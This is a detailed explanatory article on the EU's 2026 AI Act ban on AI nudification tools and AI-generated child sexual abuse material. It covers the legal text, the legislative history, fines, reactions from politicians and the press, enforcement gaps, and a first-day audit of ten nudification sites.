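# Reactions to the EU ban on AI nudification tools and the gaps critics see in it

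## What the EU banned on 2 December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the European Union began to prohibit AI systems that make nude or sexual images of real people without their consent, and AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban is an addition to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence from 2024. Article 5 lists the practices that the EU prohibits outright. The European Commission, the EU's executive, announced the ban in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, which uses the name most people now use for it. The legal text is broader than that name in some places and narrower in others, and many of the complaints about the ban arise from the difference.

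### The tools and the people in the pictures

A nudification tool, or nudifier, is an app, website or chatbot function that uses AI to turn a photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude or sexual image. One photo from a social media profile is enough. Euronews (2026) reported on 18 May that the software analyses the contours of the clothed body and replaces it with a synthetic naked one within seconds. It uses a diffusion model, which builds an image step by step from random noise. The result shows an invented body with the real person's face, which anyone who knows her will recognise.

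Such tools first became popular in 2017. Some operators openly advertise them for this purpose, while other people get the same result from software with ordinary uses. In *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence*, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch counted general-purpose face-swapping apps among the tools people use to make sexual deepfakes (realistic AI forgeries of a real person).

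Lawyers and researchers call the output of these tools non-consensual intimate imagery: nude or sexual pictures, video or audio of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent. Euronews (2026) reported on 19 May that women and girls make up 99% of deepfake victims. The same article linked the tools to blackmail and cited a study in which threats to publish sexual material without consent were associated with higher odds of suicide plans, suicide attempts and self-harm. The article of 18 May put worldwide downloads of "deepfake porn apps" at more than 705 million. These numbers are rough, because the download count does not show how many people used the apps or became victims, and one article applies the 99% to victims while the other applies it to reported incidents. It is generally agreed that the victims are overwhelmingly female, and the lawmakers describe the material as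 sexual violence "in particular" against women.

The EU acted after a surge in AI-generated sexual images, including millions of women and children generated by Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The Digital Services Act already covered part of the problem. It governs how online platforms, app stores and search engines handle illegal content, and the Commission used it to open an investigation of X, the social network that has Grok built in. But that law can only oblige a platform or search engine to run its own service properly. Tech Policy Press pointed out in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* that a stand-alone nudification app may fall outside it. Lawmakers put the ban in the AI Act because that law applies to the AI system itself, wherever people find it.

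### The wording of the ban

The new text comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The version in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws, adds two prohibitions to Article 5 and two paragraphs that limit them. Point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers intimate material of real people, and point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Paragraph 1a sets out when offering or using a system counts as a breach, and paragraph 1b exempts certain harmless edits. Digital Policy Alert, in *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*, counted three new provisions, while a reference page titled *Digital Omnibus on AI* counts two new prohibited practices.

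Under point (ba), an authority has to establish several things about the material. Recital 12, a numbered paragraph in the law's preamble, contains most of the explanation. Recitals create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

The ban covers only *realistic* material, which can be images, video, audio or something similar. The person's face, voice or body must appear credible and lifelike, but the setting can be absurd, so a convincing nude of a real woman on the surface of the moon would still qualify. The depiction doesn't have to match what the person really looks or sounds like. Without that clause, the ban would miss its main target, because nudification tools generate a naked body without an image of the real one. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies are not covered.

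The material must also show *intimate parts* or *sexually explicit activity*. Recital 12 lists the intimate parts: genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. A realistic picture of a partly undressed person that shows none of these is outside the ban unless it depicts sexually explicit activity. The lawmakers wrote no comparable list for sexually explicit activity. In practice, the word "audio" is relevant to this second category, because a cloned voice can portray a person in a sexual act but can hardly portray a body part.

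The material must also depict an *identifiable natural person*, meaning a real person whom others can recognise. An adult the software invented does not count, however lifelike the picture.

Finally, the ban does not apply if the person depicted consents. That consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", terms also found in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. It must also be "for that generation or manipulation", so posting a holiday photo or sending a partner a real nude does not count. Recital 12 mentions virtual try-on apps and medical simulations as uses that can continue with consent. It also leaves room for doctors to treat patients who are unable to consent, for instance in an emergency.

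Paragraph 1b covers edits to pictures that were already intimate. Changing the background, adding a caption or raising the brightness is not "manipulation" as long as the edit exposes no more of the body and does not change the nature of the sexual activity. An edit that exposes more of the body or changes the nature of the activity falls under the ban.

Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, as defined in the EU's 2011 directive on the sexual abuse of children, which includes both recorded material and live performances. It applies regardless of consent, and the child does not have to be identifiable or even real, because the preamble expressly includes wholly synthetic material. The exemption for harmless edits applies only to point (ba). Point (bb) instead has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which protects people who handle such material for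 a legitimate reason. Recital 13 gives the examples of police and prosecutors working on criminal cases, and of testers who check whether a system complies with the ban. INHOPE, an international network of hotlines that take reports of such material and help to get it removed, stressed in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that these rules are not a blanket ban on image generators.

Lawmakers deliberately kept the ban narrow. A ban on making pictures interferes with free expression and the freedom to run a business. In recital 14, they defend this interference as proportionate because the ban covers only realistic depictions of real people made without their consent, and requires only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards where a system has other purposes.

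### Three ways to break it

The AI Act distinguishes between providers and deployers of AI systems. A *provider* develops a system, or has one developed, and offers it under their own name. A *deployer* uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Providers can break the new ban in two ways and deployers in one. The Law Society of Ireland, in *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), listed the same three routes when negotiators reached their deal in May, and the final text kept them. A provider breaches the ban by placing the system on the EU market or putting it into service there, not by building a model that could make such images. INHOPE noted that the ban can therefore also apply to companies based outside the EU.

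**Offering a system made for the purpose.** Suppose a company runs a website where visitors upload a photo of a dressed woman and pay for a nude version, and the front page advertises this service. Generating such images is the system's intended purpose, so the company is in breach as soon as it offers the site to people in the EU. Filters against some of the worst requests would not make it legal, because under the text safeguards count only for systems with another purpose. (The European Parliament's own summary reads as though good safeguards could make any system legal.) A business that makes nude images of consenting adults is in a different position, but Recital 12 expects it to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person in the picture. A box in which the uploader ticks "I have permission" would hardly be enough, since the uploader is usually somebody else.

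The ban covers **offering a system without adequate safeguards**, even if nobody designed it to make nudes. The provider breaks the law only if the outcome is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible", takes no significant technical modification, and the provider has neither prevented nor corrected it. An example is a general photo editor that repeatedly produces realistic nudes when users upload pictures of colleagues and ask for them without clothes, while the company has no filter and does nothing when women complain. A single freak image would not show that the outcome is reproducible, and a provider with reasonable and adequate safeguards does not break the law merely because one determined user gets past them. The duty is therefore milder than some of the early coverage suggested. Euronews wrote in May that the deal made developers of large models directly responsible if people used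 their systems to create non-consensual nudes. Under the final text, they are responsible for missing or inadequate safeguards, and recital 12 measures adequacy against the state of the art.

The safeguards must both prevent the images and correct misuse that the provider has observed or others have reported. A company that launches with decent filters but then ignores complaints can therefore still be in breach.

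**Using a system for the purpose.** Suppose the owner of a celebrity gossip site gets round the working filters of a lawful image generator and makes a nude of a television presenter to draw visitors. The generator's provider may have done everything right, but the owner, as a deployer, breaches the ban by using the system for the purpose of generating such an image, even if he never publishes it. A deployer without that intent is not in breach. A clothing retailer that uses the careless photo editor from the previous example for its catalogue does nothing wrong, although the editor's provider does, and a user who generates such an image by accident does not breach the ban either.

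The gossip-site owner counts as a deployer because he runs a business. The definition excludes personal activity, so it does not cover a man who makes the same picture of his neighbour at home, for himself. Criminal law determines whether he has committed an offence. The Digital Omnibus does not change that law or the remedies that national law gives people to protect their image and privacy.

### How the ban became law

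The ban is part of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the AI Act for business. The largest item in the proposal was a delay to the act's heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers, schools, lenders and police use to make decisions about people. Those duties were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities. The final law adds two outright prohibitions but postpones the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

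Parliament adopted its position, which included the nudification ban, on 26 March 2026. The vote was 569 in favour and 45 against, with 23 abstentions, according to Heise online's *EU Parliament wants to ban Nudifier apps*. Negotiators for Parliament and for the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. Both votes were on the whole package, including the delays, so the fall from 569 to 423 is not evidence that support for the ban had weakened. The Council approved the text on 29 June, the presidents of the two institutions signed the act on 8 July, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

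The law entered into force three days later. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), called it the first substantive amendment to the AI Act. Lawmakers gave companies until 2 December to comply with the ban. That day, the Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines on how to interpret the new prohibitions. It is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish technology site Techkoll in *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Companies therefore have to comply for at least five weeks before the Commission can finalise its guidelines.

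Since the same date, providers whose generative systems were on the market before August have also had to mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form. The legal scholar Luiza Jarovsky (2026) discusses this requirement alongside the ban in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Providers that leave out the marking can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, and the maximum fine for breaking the ban is more than double that.

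### The fine

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover for the previous financial year, whichever is higher. This is the AI Act's highest maximum fine, and it applies to every practice banned under Article 5. The 7% limit is the higher one for companies with turnover above 500 million euros, so a company with turnover of 10 billion euros could be fined up to 700 million.

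Article 99 of the AI Act caps the fine for small and medium-sized enterprises at whichever of the two figures is *lower*, and the Digital Omnibus did not change that. An operator with a turnover of 2 million euros would face a fine of at most 140,000 euros. The headline figure is therefore a much better guide to the risk for a large AI company than for a small business that runs a single nudification site. National market surveillance authorities will decide most cases, and the Commission's AI Office will decide some. If the same conduct is also a crime, prosecutors can still bring charges, but member states must ensure that nobody is punished twice for the same offence.

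## How officials, politicians and the press received the ban

Hardly anyone who commented on the ban in its first days objected to its aim. Politicians from rival parties claimed credit for it, and newspapers that doubted it would achieve much still described it as progress. People disagreed about the wording, enforcement, and how much of the abuse a ban on tools can stop. Enforcement drew the sharpest criticism in December, some of it from the political group that says it proposed the ban.

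### Why go after the tools

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, made the main official argument in a statement the European Commission published on 2 December. She called non-consensual deepfake nudes a form of gender-based violence that mainly targets women and girls. She said that removing the images after the harm is done, or being transparent about them, was "not nearly enough".

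She thinks the two other remedies that EU law offers, removal and transparency, fall short. Suppose a boy uses AI to make a nude of a classmate and posts it where the rest of their year can see it. The platform deletes it the same evening, but by then dozens of pupils have seen it and a few have saved copies. Labelling the picture as AI-generated would hardly have helped, because the pupils may already know it is fake and share it anyway. To protect the girl from this, the law has to target the tool before the picture is made.

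Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, and Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right EPP group, steered the Digital Omnibus through Parliament as co-rapporteurs. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) quotes McNamara making much the same case as Virkkunen, but from the victim's side. He said that for too long victims had to seek a remedy once they discovered an image, and "now we are stopping it at source". His point about discovery adds to hers, because a victim who never finds an image cannot ask for its removal, however good the removal procedure is.

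In a longer statement reproduced in Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*, McNamara described someone sharing a photo from a family gathering online or with a friend, and a stranger or acquaintance turning it into something "deeply violating". The victim did nothing careless, so advice to be careful with photos would not have protected her. McNamara said the image may stay online, out of her control, forever.

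McNamara promised more than the law provides. A ban stops images at source only if operators comply or are forced to. He also said that people who deliberately use AI to create these images "must be prohibited from doing so", but the AI Act leaves private use at home to national criminal law.

Several politicians claimed credit for the ban, which suggests they did not expect voters to dislike it. McNamara said he had made sure the issue was included in the omnibus. The Greens/EFA group, which brings together Green and regionalist members of Parliament, traced the ban to its own initiative in *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* (2026), a March press release. In it, the group's negotiator Kim van Sparrentak called the ban "a huge win for women's rights and child protection". Both accounts can be true, since one group can propose a measure and a rapporteur from another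 can see it through negotiations. When Parliament approved the final text in June, it quoted one of its negotiators as being proud that Parliament had fought for the ban.

The omnibus law that contained the ban was less popular than the ban itself. AlgorithmWatch called the ban one of the few positive proposals in the omnibus but objected to the attempt to remove safeguards from the AI Act in the same process. A member of Parliament who shared that view could vote against the omnibus without opposing the ban.

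### Whether the ban came too late

Some supporters were angry that the ban had taken so long. Mary McGill, who researches online abuse of women at the University of Galway, wrote about it in the Irish Examiner after negotiators reached their deal in May. In *Laws on AI sexual abuse images are too late for many victims*, she welcomed the ban but wrote that it came after predictable harms had already occurred.

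Her argument starts with researchers' warnings, made before the Grok scandal, that people used nudification tools overwhelmingly against women and girls, and with little regard for consent. Regulators did not treat the problem as urgent until Grok brought it into the mainstream. McGill cited estimates that Grok could produce more than 6,000 nudified images an hour, compared with fewer than a hundred for other nudification tools. X also had over 550 million members and a button for sharing the images. The public was quickly outraged, but no quick remedy followed. X eventually introduced guardrails, but they did little for the people already pictured.

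McGill's main claim is that if governments had prohibited nudification tools in their early versions, the function would have been less likely to end up inside one of the world's largest social networks. Nobody can test this, and it depends on what the earlier law would have said. A ban on purpose-built nudification apps alone would not have covered Grok, which is a general chatbot. To cover Grok, the law would have needed something like the present rule on inadequate safeguards. Otherwise, it could only have worked indirectly, by making large companies wary of a function already banned in small companies' apps. That effect is plausible but much weaker than a legal duty.

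McNamara explained the delay differently, telling Euronews in May that he did not think policymakers had underestimated the development of AI, but that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty". Until the ban, EU law dealt with nudification mainly as a matter of illegal content, privacy and transparency, and had no rule aimed at the tools themselves. McNamara's account describes this gap accurately but does not explain why it lasted so long. McGill's argument is more convincing on this point, because nudification tools were already in circulation when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, yet lawmakers left them off its list of prohibited practices.

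In October, The Irish Times also criticised the delay, saying in a photo caption in *AI deepfakes* (2026) that it had taken "far too long" to get to a ban. The paper urged companies that had enabled the abuse, "intentionally or not", to examine their own conduct, and proposed in its headline that they should no longer be able to use "we didn't mean it" as an excuse. The ban largely removes that excuse, because a provider without adequate safeguards cannot defend itself by saying that it built its image editor for something else.

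### Two opposite complaints about the wording

Most of the detailed objections to the wording date from when negotiators could still change it. In *Addition to the AI Act*, an April policy brief for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) welcomed the planned ban as an important step towards protecting victims. They also warned that lawmakers had to design it carefully so that it would not apply to legitimate uses.

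One of their concerns was software that anyone can download and alter. Köver (2026) summarised the group's reasoning in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, a guide to the ban for the German digital-rights news site netzpolitik.org. The group argued that making developers of open models liable for any misuse by strangers would cripple independent research and leave the market to the few corporations that already dominate it. Köver thought the final rules take account of this, because anyone who deliberately removes such a model's safeguards becomes responsible for the result.

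Tech Policy Press worried instead that companies could do too little and still comply. Its article pointed out that the earlier proposals from Parliament and the Council required effective safeguards without explaining what would be sufficient, so each provider could interpret "effectiveness" for itself. The article recommended that providers explain in detail how their safeguards work, in a form that independent technologists could test.

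Both complaints come from the same uncertainty, and which one proves right may depend on the company. A large provider facing a fine of up to 7% of its turnover has a reason to block more than the ban requires, which critics call overblocking. It might refuse to edit holiday photos in swimwear or to illustrate a leaflet on breast examination, since a disappointed customer costs it far less than a fine. A small operator that doesn't expect regulators to check has the opposite incentive and will call a token filter effective.

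Overblocking is so far a prediction, and the ban's narrow wording makes it less likely. Köver noted that companies such as OpenAI and Google already block requests to show a person naked or in a sexual act, so the ban may change less for them than the size of the fine suggests. The Commission's final guidelines could settle some of the doubtful cases.

### A speed limit without cameras

Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of Parliament whom deepfake makers have targeted, compared a ban without enforcement to a "speed limit without speed cameras", NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported. She said women in Europe needed protection, not "another promise". She was responding to research commissioned by Green members, which found that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online on the day the ban began.

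Benjamin Shultz, one of the researchers who tested the sites, told WIRED that the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). Neither he nor Schilling argued against the law itself. Schilling's group, Greens/EFA, had celebrated the ban in March, and its campaign page, *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, states, "Now the ban has to be enforced."

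A test on the first day cannot show how well the authorities will enforce the ban, because even a fast regulator needs more than a few hours to open a case, hear the operator and reach a decision. But the operators had known the date since the law appeared in the Official Journal in July, and most evidently felt no need to leave, so Schilling's comparison holds in that respect.

The comparison with speed cameras fits less well in another respect. Cameras catch drivers whom the police would otherwise miss, whereas nudification sites advertise to the public and are easy to find. It is harder to establish who runs a site, and to collect a fine from someone who may live outside the EU and hide behind a string of companies. Some drivers keep to the limit even without cameras because they could lose their licence. A company with offices, staff and paying customers in Europe also has something to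 lose, so the ban may influence large providers well before any authority issues a fine.

In June, a national communications regulator told Tech Policy Press that the practical arrangements for enforcing the ban were "not yet fully defined at the EU level". Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* reported that the open questions included how national authorities and the Commission's AI Office would divide the work. In October, two months before the start of the ban, Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, opened a session in Strasbourg by urging the member states to enforce it, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament pressures EU states to enforce ban on 'nudifier' apps* (2026).

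Some of the authorities enforcing the ban are very new to the job. NewsIreland.EU noted that Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, had set up its AI office only five months earlier, though the office is supposed to be at the forefront of enforcement. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, took on the task in the summer. Köver cited a report that it had received more than 40 new positions for the work. She wrote that the ban was meant to end nudification tools, "at least in theory", and devoted much of her guide to who would enforce it and how that might work in practice.

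Virkkunen replied that the Commission "will not hesitate" to hold providers to account if they do too little. But national authorities handle most cases under the AI Act, and the Commission cannot do their work for them. It could use the Digital Services Act immediately, and on the first day it sent Google, Apple and Meta questions about nudification tools on their services. The Commission also said that individuals and organisations can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, and it opened an online complaint form for systems that the AI Office supervises.

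Complaints could help a great deal, especially if organisations with lawyers file them. But if the system relied on complaints from victims, the woman in the picture would again have to find it and start the proceedings herself, which is the problem McNamara said the ban would end.

### A first step towards what?

Other reactions were about what the ban cannot do even if the authorities enforce it well. In *A first step or a cure-all* (2026), Euronews' fact-checking team asked whether the ban would keep all illegal material from "slipping through the cracks". The headline of the French version, *L’UE interdit les outils de « nudification »* (2026), describes the ban as a first step against sexual deepfakes.

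No official had said the ban would solve the whole problem, and supporters and critics can both call it a "first step" without agreeing on what should follow. Child Helpline International, a network of telephone and online helplines for children that had lobbied for the ban, wrote in *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* that the step was critical but "only half of the work". For the other half, it wanted the ban to be implemented and enforced effectively as the technology changes.

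Before the ban took effect, Manon Leijten, a board member of the Dutch consumer and competition regulator ACM, welcomed the idea but said close cooperation between regulators, police and prosecutors was indispensable even with a ban. Under the AI Act, regulators can pursue the company behind a tool, but they need the police and prosecutors to deal with its private users.

The technology press paid particular attention to how people find the tools. In *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, written for The Next Web, Stanciuc (2026) put the maximum fine in the headline and the Commission's questions to Google, Apple and Meta directly beneath it. Benton's (2026) Euronews report, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, opened with the start of the ban and the same questions. This focus makes sense because an operator who ignores a fine still needs customers, and app stores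 and search engines bring them in. Köver doubted that pressure on these companies would be enough, since providers can also operate in what she called the last corners of the internet, far from the big platforms. Pressure on app stores would still make the tools harder for casual users to come across, but it would do little to stop determined ones.

The broadest doubt came from an Irish Times column on 3 December, *EU ban on nudification apps is a victory of sorts* (2026), whose headline adds that "the war is far from over". The column set the ban against what the public had been told about AI, which was that it would be a transformational technology. It said AI has brought some benefits but has also "chipped away at trust".

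Nudification is a concrete example of that complaint. Anyone with a photo of a woman can now make a convincing nude image of her, so she has to trust everyone who might see the photo, including strangers. Some women will respond by posting less or staying out of public life. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann called this a "silencing effect" and argued that it limits democratic participation. It can affect women even if no such image of them exists, because they know someone could make one. Taking the most popular sites offline would reduce the number of new images, but a woman who has deleted her photos for fear of these tools still couldn't tell when it was safe to repost them.

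## The ten most-visited nudification sites on the first day

The charge that nobody enforces the ban, which Schilling summed up in her speed-camera comparison, rests largely on one small audit. Alexios Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz found that nine of the ten most-visited nudification websites were open to visitors from the EU on 2 December. They published the results in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) in Indicator, a publication about digital deception. Shultz is lead researcher at the American Sunlight Project, a Washington organisation that exposes online harms. He also has a data fellowship at the Berlin think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, which published its own analysis of the tests.

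Accounts differ on who commissioned the analysis. NewsIreland.EU reported that Green members of the European Parliament had. The Austrian Green party (Grüne, 2026) credited the analysis to Agora and Indicator in a press release that afternoon, without mentioning a commission, while Mantzarlis called it Indicator's own. These accounts would be consistent if the Greens had commissioned only Agora's part. The result suited the Greens, who had campaigned for the ban and were now pressing the European Commission to enforce it. That is a reason to check the findings, though political interest can hardly have affected the main one, which depends only on whether each site opens in a German browser. Outsiders will find it awkward to check because Mantzarlis refers to the sites only by short codes, to avoid advertising them, and reserves the full list for paying members.

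### Ten sites and one invented person

The web traffic company Similarweb estimates that the ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, of which 6.3 million, or about one in six, came from the EU. These are totals of visits, not of people or pictures, so one person who opens a site every evening for a month adds about thirty. A visit is also counted when someone only glances at the front page and leaves.

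Ten sites are a small part of the field. In *Mapping the ’Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies online harms, identified 181 websites that turn uploaded photos of real people into nude pictures or videos. Together they had over 40 million unique visitors a month, and the largest alone had 9 million, so the ten biggest must account for much more of the use than their number suggests. Dividing Indicator's figure by ISD's would not give the ten sites' exact share, because Indicator counted visits and ISD counted visitors. The audit also left out phone apps and chatbots. The European Commission says app stores are often the main way people get nudification apps, so even a complete survey of websites would miss a good deal.

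On the morning of 2 December, the researchers checked whether the ten sites opened in Germany and Italy, and nine did. This shows that those sites were available in the EU, though not necessarily in all 27 member states. Germany already had an enforcer, so the sites were not open only in countries that had yet to appoint one. With millions of visits a month from the EU, an operator outside Europe would find it hard to argue that people in Germany can merely reach its site and that it doesn't offer the service there.

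The researchers also tested the sites with a photorealistic AI-generated image, because uploading a real person's photo without consent would have created a new victim. None of the ten sites rejected the image on content grounds. Eight began to undress the person in it without asking for payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Grüne gave the last figure as five, but six comes from the researchers' own article and is the better number to use.

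The researchers tested ten sites, although only nine were reachable on the first morning of the ban. Most likely they uploaded the picture on an earlier day, when all ten still worked, and that morning checked only whether the sites opened. The tenth site may also have blocked visitors from Germany and Italy while staying open elsewhere, in which case the researchers could have tested it from another country. If the first explanation is right, the picture test shows how the sites behaved shortly before the ban, and an operator could in theory have added a filter overnight, though it is hard to believe that nine of them did.

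The results are also stronger for some sites than for others. Six sites accepted the upload and produced a finished nude without blocking the request. Two more started the process but showed no nude for free, more likely because they wanted payment than because a filter stopped the last step. The last two required payment before starting, so the test shows only that they accepted the upload. Free samples are a normal way to sell this service. Köver described sites where the first few pictures are free and a new user needs only an email address.

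### The problem with a synthetic face

The ban protects only identifiable people, and the person in the test picture does not exist, so the nudes the sites made for the researchers were not prohibited. An operator could tell a regulator this and add that its software would have refused a photo of a real woman.

To keep that promise, the site would have to tell from the picture whether a person is real or invented, which is difficult with the photorealistic image the researchers chose. A filter that blocks a list of famous faces would fit the operator's story. It would block a photo of a minister and allow the synthetic person, so the audit would have missed it. But it would not protect a schoolgirl or a colleague, who would not be on the list. Refusing to undress any realistic person would protect everyone, and a site with that rule would have rejected the test picture.

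Mantzarlis and Shultz wrote only that it was "not clear" that the sites could prevent non-consensual images, and their article's subtitle adds that nobody can verify the sites' safeguards. The Greens' press release went further, saying that none of the tested sites had effective protection, and NewsIreland.EU reported a warning from the researchers that the sites lacked "meaningful safeguards". The stronger claim is probably true, but the picture test alone does not prove it.

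The sites' own pages are better evidence. The sites advertise that they can remove the clothes from people in uploaded photos, and many can also turn a photo into an explicit video, with a menu of sex acts and poses. A provider breaks the ban by offering a system intended for making non-consensual nudes. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by what its provider writes about it, including instructions for use and "promotional or sales materials and statements" (quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 5*). A regulator could therefore start a case against such a site with screenshots of its front page, without uploading a picture to test it.

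The operator can answer this too, because the same definition includes the "conditions of use", and the site's conditions require users to have the consent of the person in the photo. On that reading, the site's purpose is to make nudes of people who have consented, which the ban allows. Whether this defence works depends on how the sites establish consent.

### A box that everyone ticks

Nine of the ten sites mention consent only in their terms of use, mostly as a simple tick box, according to Grüne. Mantzarlis and Shultz said checkboxes and pop-up warnings appeared to be the sites' main way of complying with the law.

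Suppose a man uploads a beach photo of a colleague and ticks a box next to the words "I have the consent of the person in this picture". The operator now has a record that somebody ticked the box, but the colleague has never heard of the site. She can't have given informed or explicit consent, because nobody has told her anything and she hasn't said anything. His statement is at best a report of her consent, and he has an obvious reason to lie.

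The consent box does not even separate honest users from dishonest ones, because a man willing to undress a colleague without asking her is unlikely to object to ticking it falsely. If 50 of 1,000 uploads come from people who have permission, and everyone ticks the box because the site won't continue otherwise, the share of uploads with consent stays at 5%. Even if one in ten of the dishonest users felt uneasy and left, the share would rise only to about 5.5%.

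A nudification site has far less reason to trust a customer who ticks the consent box than a print shop has to trust one who orders a photo mug. The print shop may ask customers to confirm that they have the rights to the picture, and nobody expects it to check, because most of them took the photo themselves and a false answer does little harm. On a nudification site, a false answer leads to exactly the harm the ban is supposed to prevent. The box does tell users that consent matters, which some may not have considered, and it could later help a prosecutor show that a user knew he needed permission.

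To meet the standard of proof in recital 12, a site would probably have to contact the person in the photo, confirm that whoever replies is that person, explain what it will make, and keep a record it could show to an authority. A woman who had agreed would have to prove her identity to a company she may have good reason to distrust, and the company would then hold her identity details alongside her nude picture. This process would also drive away every customer who had not asked for permission, so few sites are likely to adopt it voluntarily.

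ISD found that 163 of the 181 nudification sites it examined were accessible from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026, and that only two of those did anything to verify that users were over 18. Sites that don't check their users' ages are unlikely to check whether the people depicted have agreed to appear naked.

### Inspections and donated photos

Mantzarlis and Shultz argued that for the ban to work, regulators will need either full visibility into how nudification sites process the pictures users upload, or a safe harbour for testing with real photos that people have donated. A safe harbour legally protects people from punishment if they follow certain rules.

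An inspector who could see a site's whole system could find out whether any software checks photos before the undressing starts, what it checks for, and how often it has rejected photos. She could also see whether the operator has consent records and which AI model makes the picture (at least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, which anyone can download). An outside tester can't learn most of this, because she sees only what goes in and what comes out.

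Much of the legal power for this already exists. Recital 33 of the Digital Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office the same powers as a national market surveillance authority, and the EU added specific rules for the Office's information requests and on-site inspections. The EU's general 2019 regulation on market surveillance also allows national authorities to obtain products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. But authorities need premises to inspect and an address for their requests, so an anonymous operator outside the EU can ignore both. This remedy is therefore weakest against the operators most likely to break the law.

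A test with donated photos would not need the operator's cooperation. A volunteer would give investigators an ordinary photo of herself, and they would upload it as any customer would. If the site returned a nude, the operator could no longer claim that its filters stop pictures of real people, a claim that the test with a synthetic face could not rule out.

The nude produced in the test would again not be prohibited material, because the ban applies to images made without the person's consent and the volunteer has consented. But a regulator does not have to catch the site producing an unlawful image, because the breach lies in offering the system. The test would show that the site generates a nude of an identifiable person without any contact with her, and so with no way of establishing that she had agreed.

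One reason to give testers legal protection even when the volunteer agrees is that the passage on testers in recital 13 covers only child sexual abuse material. The law has no matching passage for intimate images of adults, so testers would have to rely entirely on the volunteer's consent and their own country's criminal law on making such images. Testers may also face lawsuits from the people they investigate. Someone threatened Indicator with a lawsuit in the United Arab Emirates over an earlier investigation, *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*.

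The Commission could help testers a little by saying in its final guidelines that testing with a volunteer's explicit consent is not a prohibited use. It could not promise immunity from national criminal law, because that would take legislation.

The volunteer would bear the greatest risk. Her photo and the resulting nude would be stored on the servers of a company that regulators suspect of breaking the law, and nobody could make sure that it deleted them. She would need to know this to give informed consent. This is a lot to ask of someone for the sake of evidence, although a public authority that ran the tests could at least limit the number of uploads and help her if the picture appeared somewhere.

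Regulators may not need inspections or realistic tests to get started on purpose-built sites like these ten. They can read what the sites advertise and then ask the operators to demonstrate consent, which ticked boxes alone don't do convincingly. The case for inspections and realistic tests is stronger for general image generators, because regulators have to find out how well the safeguards work.

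### What a first-day count can show

The count came too early to measure enforcement, so it can show only how operators reacted to the announcement of the ban. The terms of the one site that had disappeared were governed by Estonian law. Estonia is in the EU, so the operator may have expected that an authority or court could reach it and closed the site for fear of a fine. This one case doesn't establish the reason, though, because the site may also have had a technical fault or moved to a new name. ISD's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* warned that new versions quickly appear after a tool's removal, often exploiting the old one's notoriety.

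Australia's experience suggests that operators respond when a regulator targets them by name. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety commissioner, reported that its enforcement action had prompted a response from a UK-based provider of three of the world's most widely used nudification services, according to Biometric Update's *Nudify apps face the wrath of online safety regulators*. If European authorities do the same, the first results will come months after the ban starts, and a count from the first morning could not have predicted them.

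Later counts could mislead in the opposite direction. If all nine sites were gone by next summer and nine new ones had taken over their customers, the Commission could still present that as a success. This has happened before on a smaller scale. Indicator reported that some nudification sites had shut down over two years of moderation, lawsuits and regulation, while the industry adapted. Graphika's *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, which drew on monitoring between August 2025 and March 2026, likewise described the services as tenacious and adaptive despite regulation. Graphika said profit drives the business, and the profit remains as long as customers can find a replacement site.

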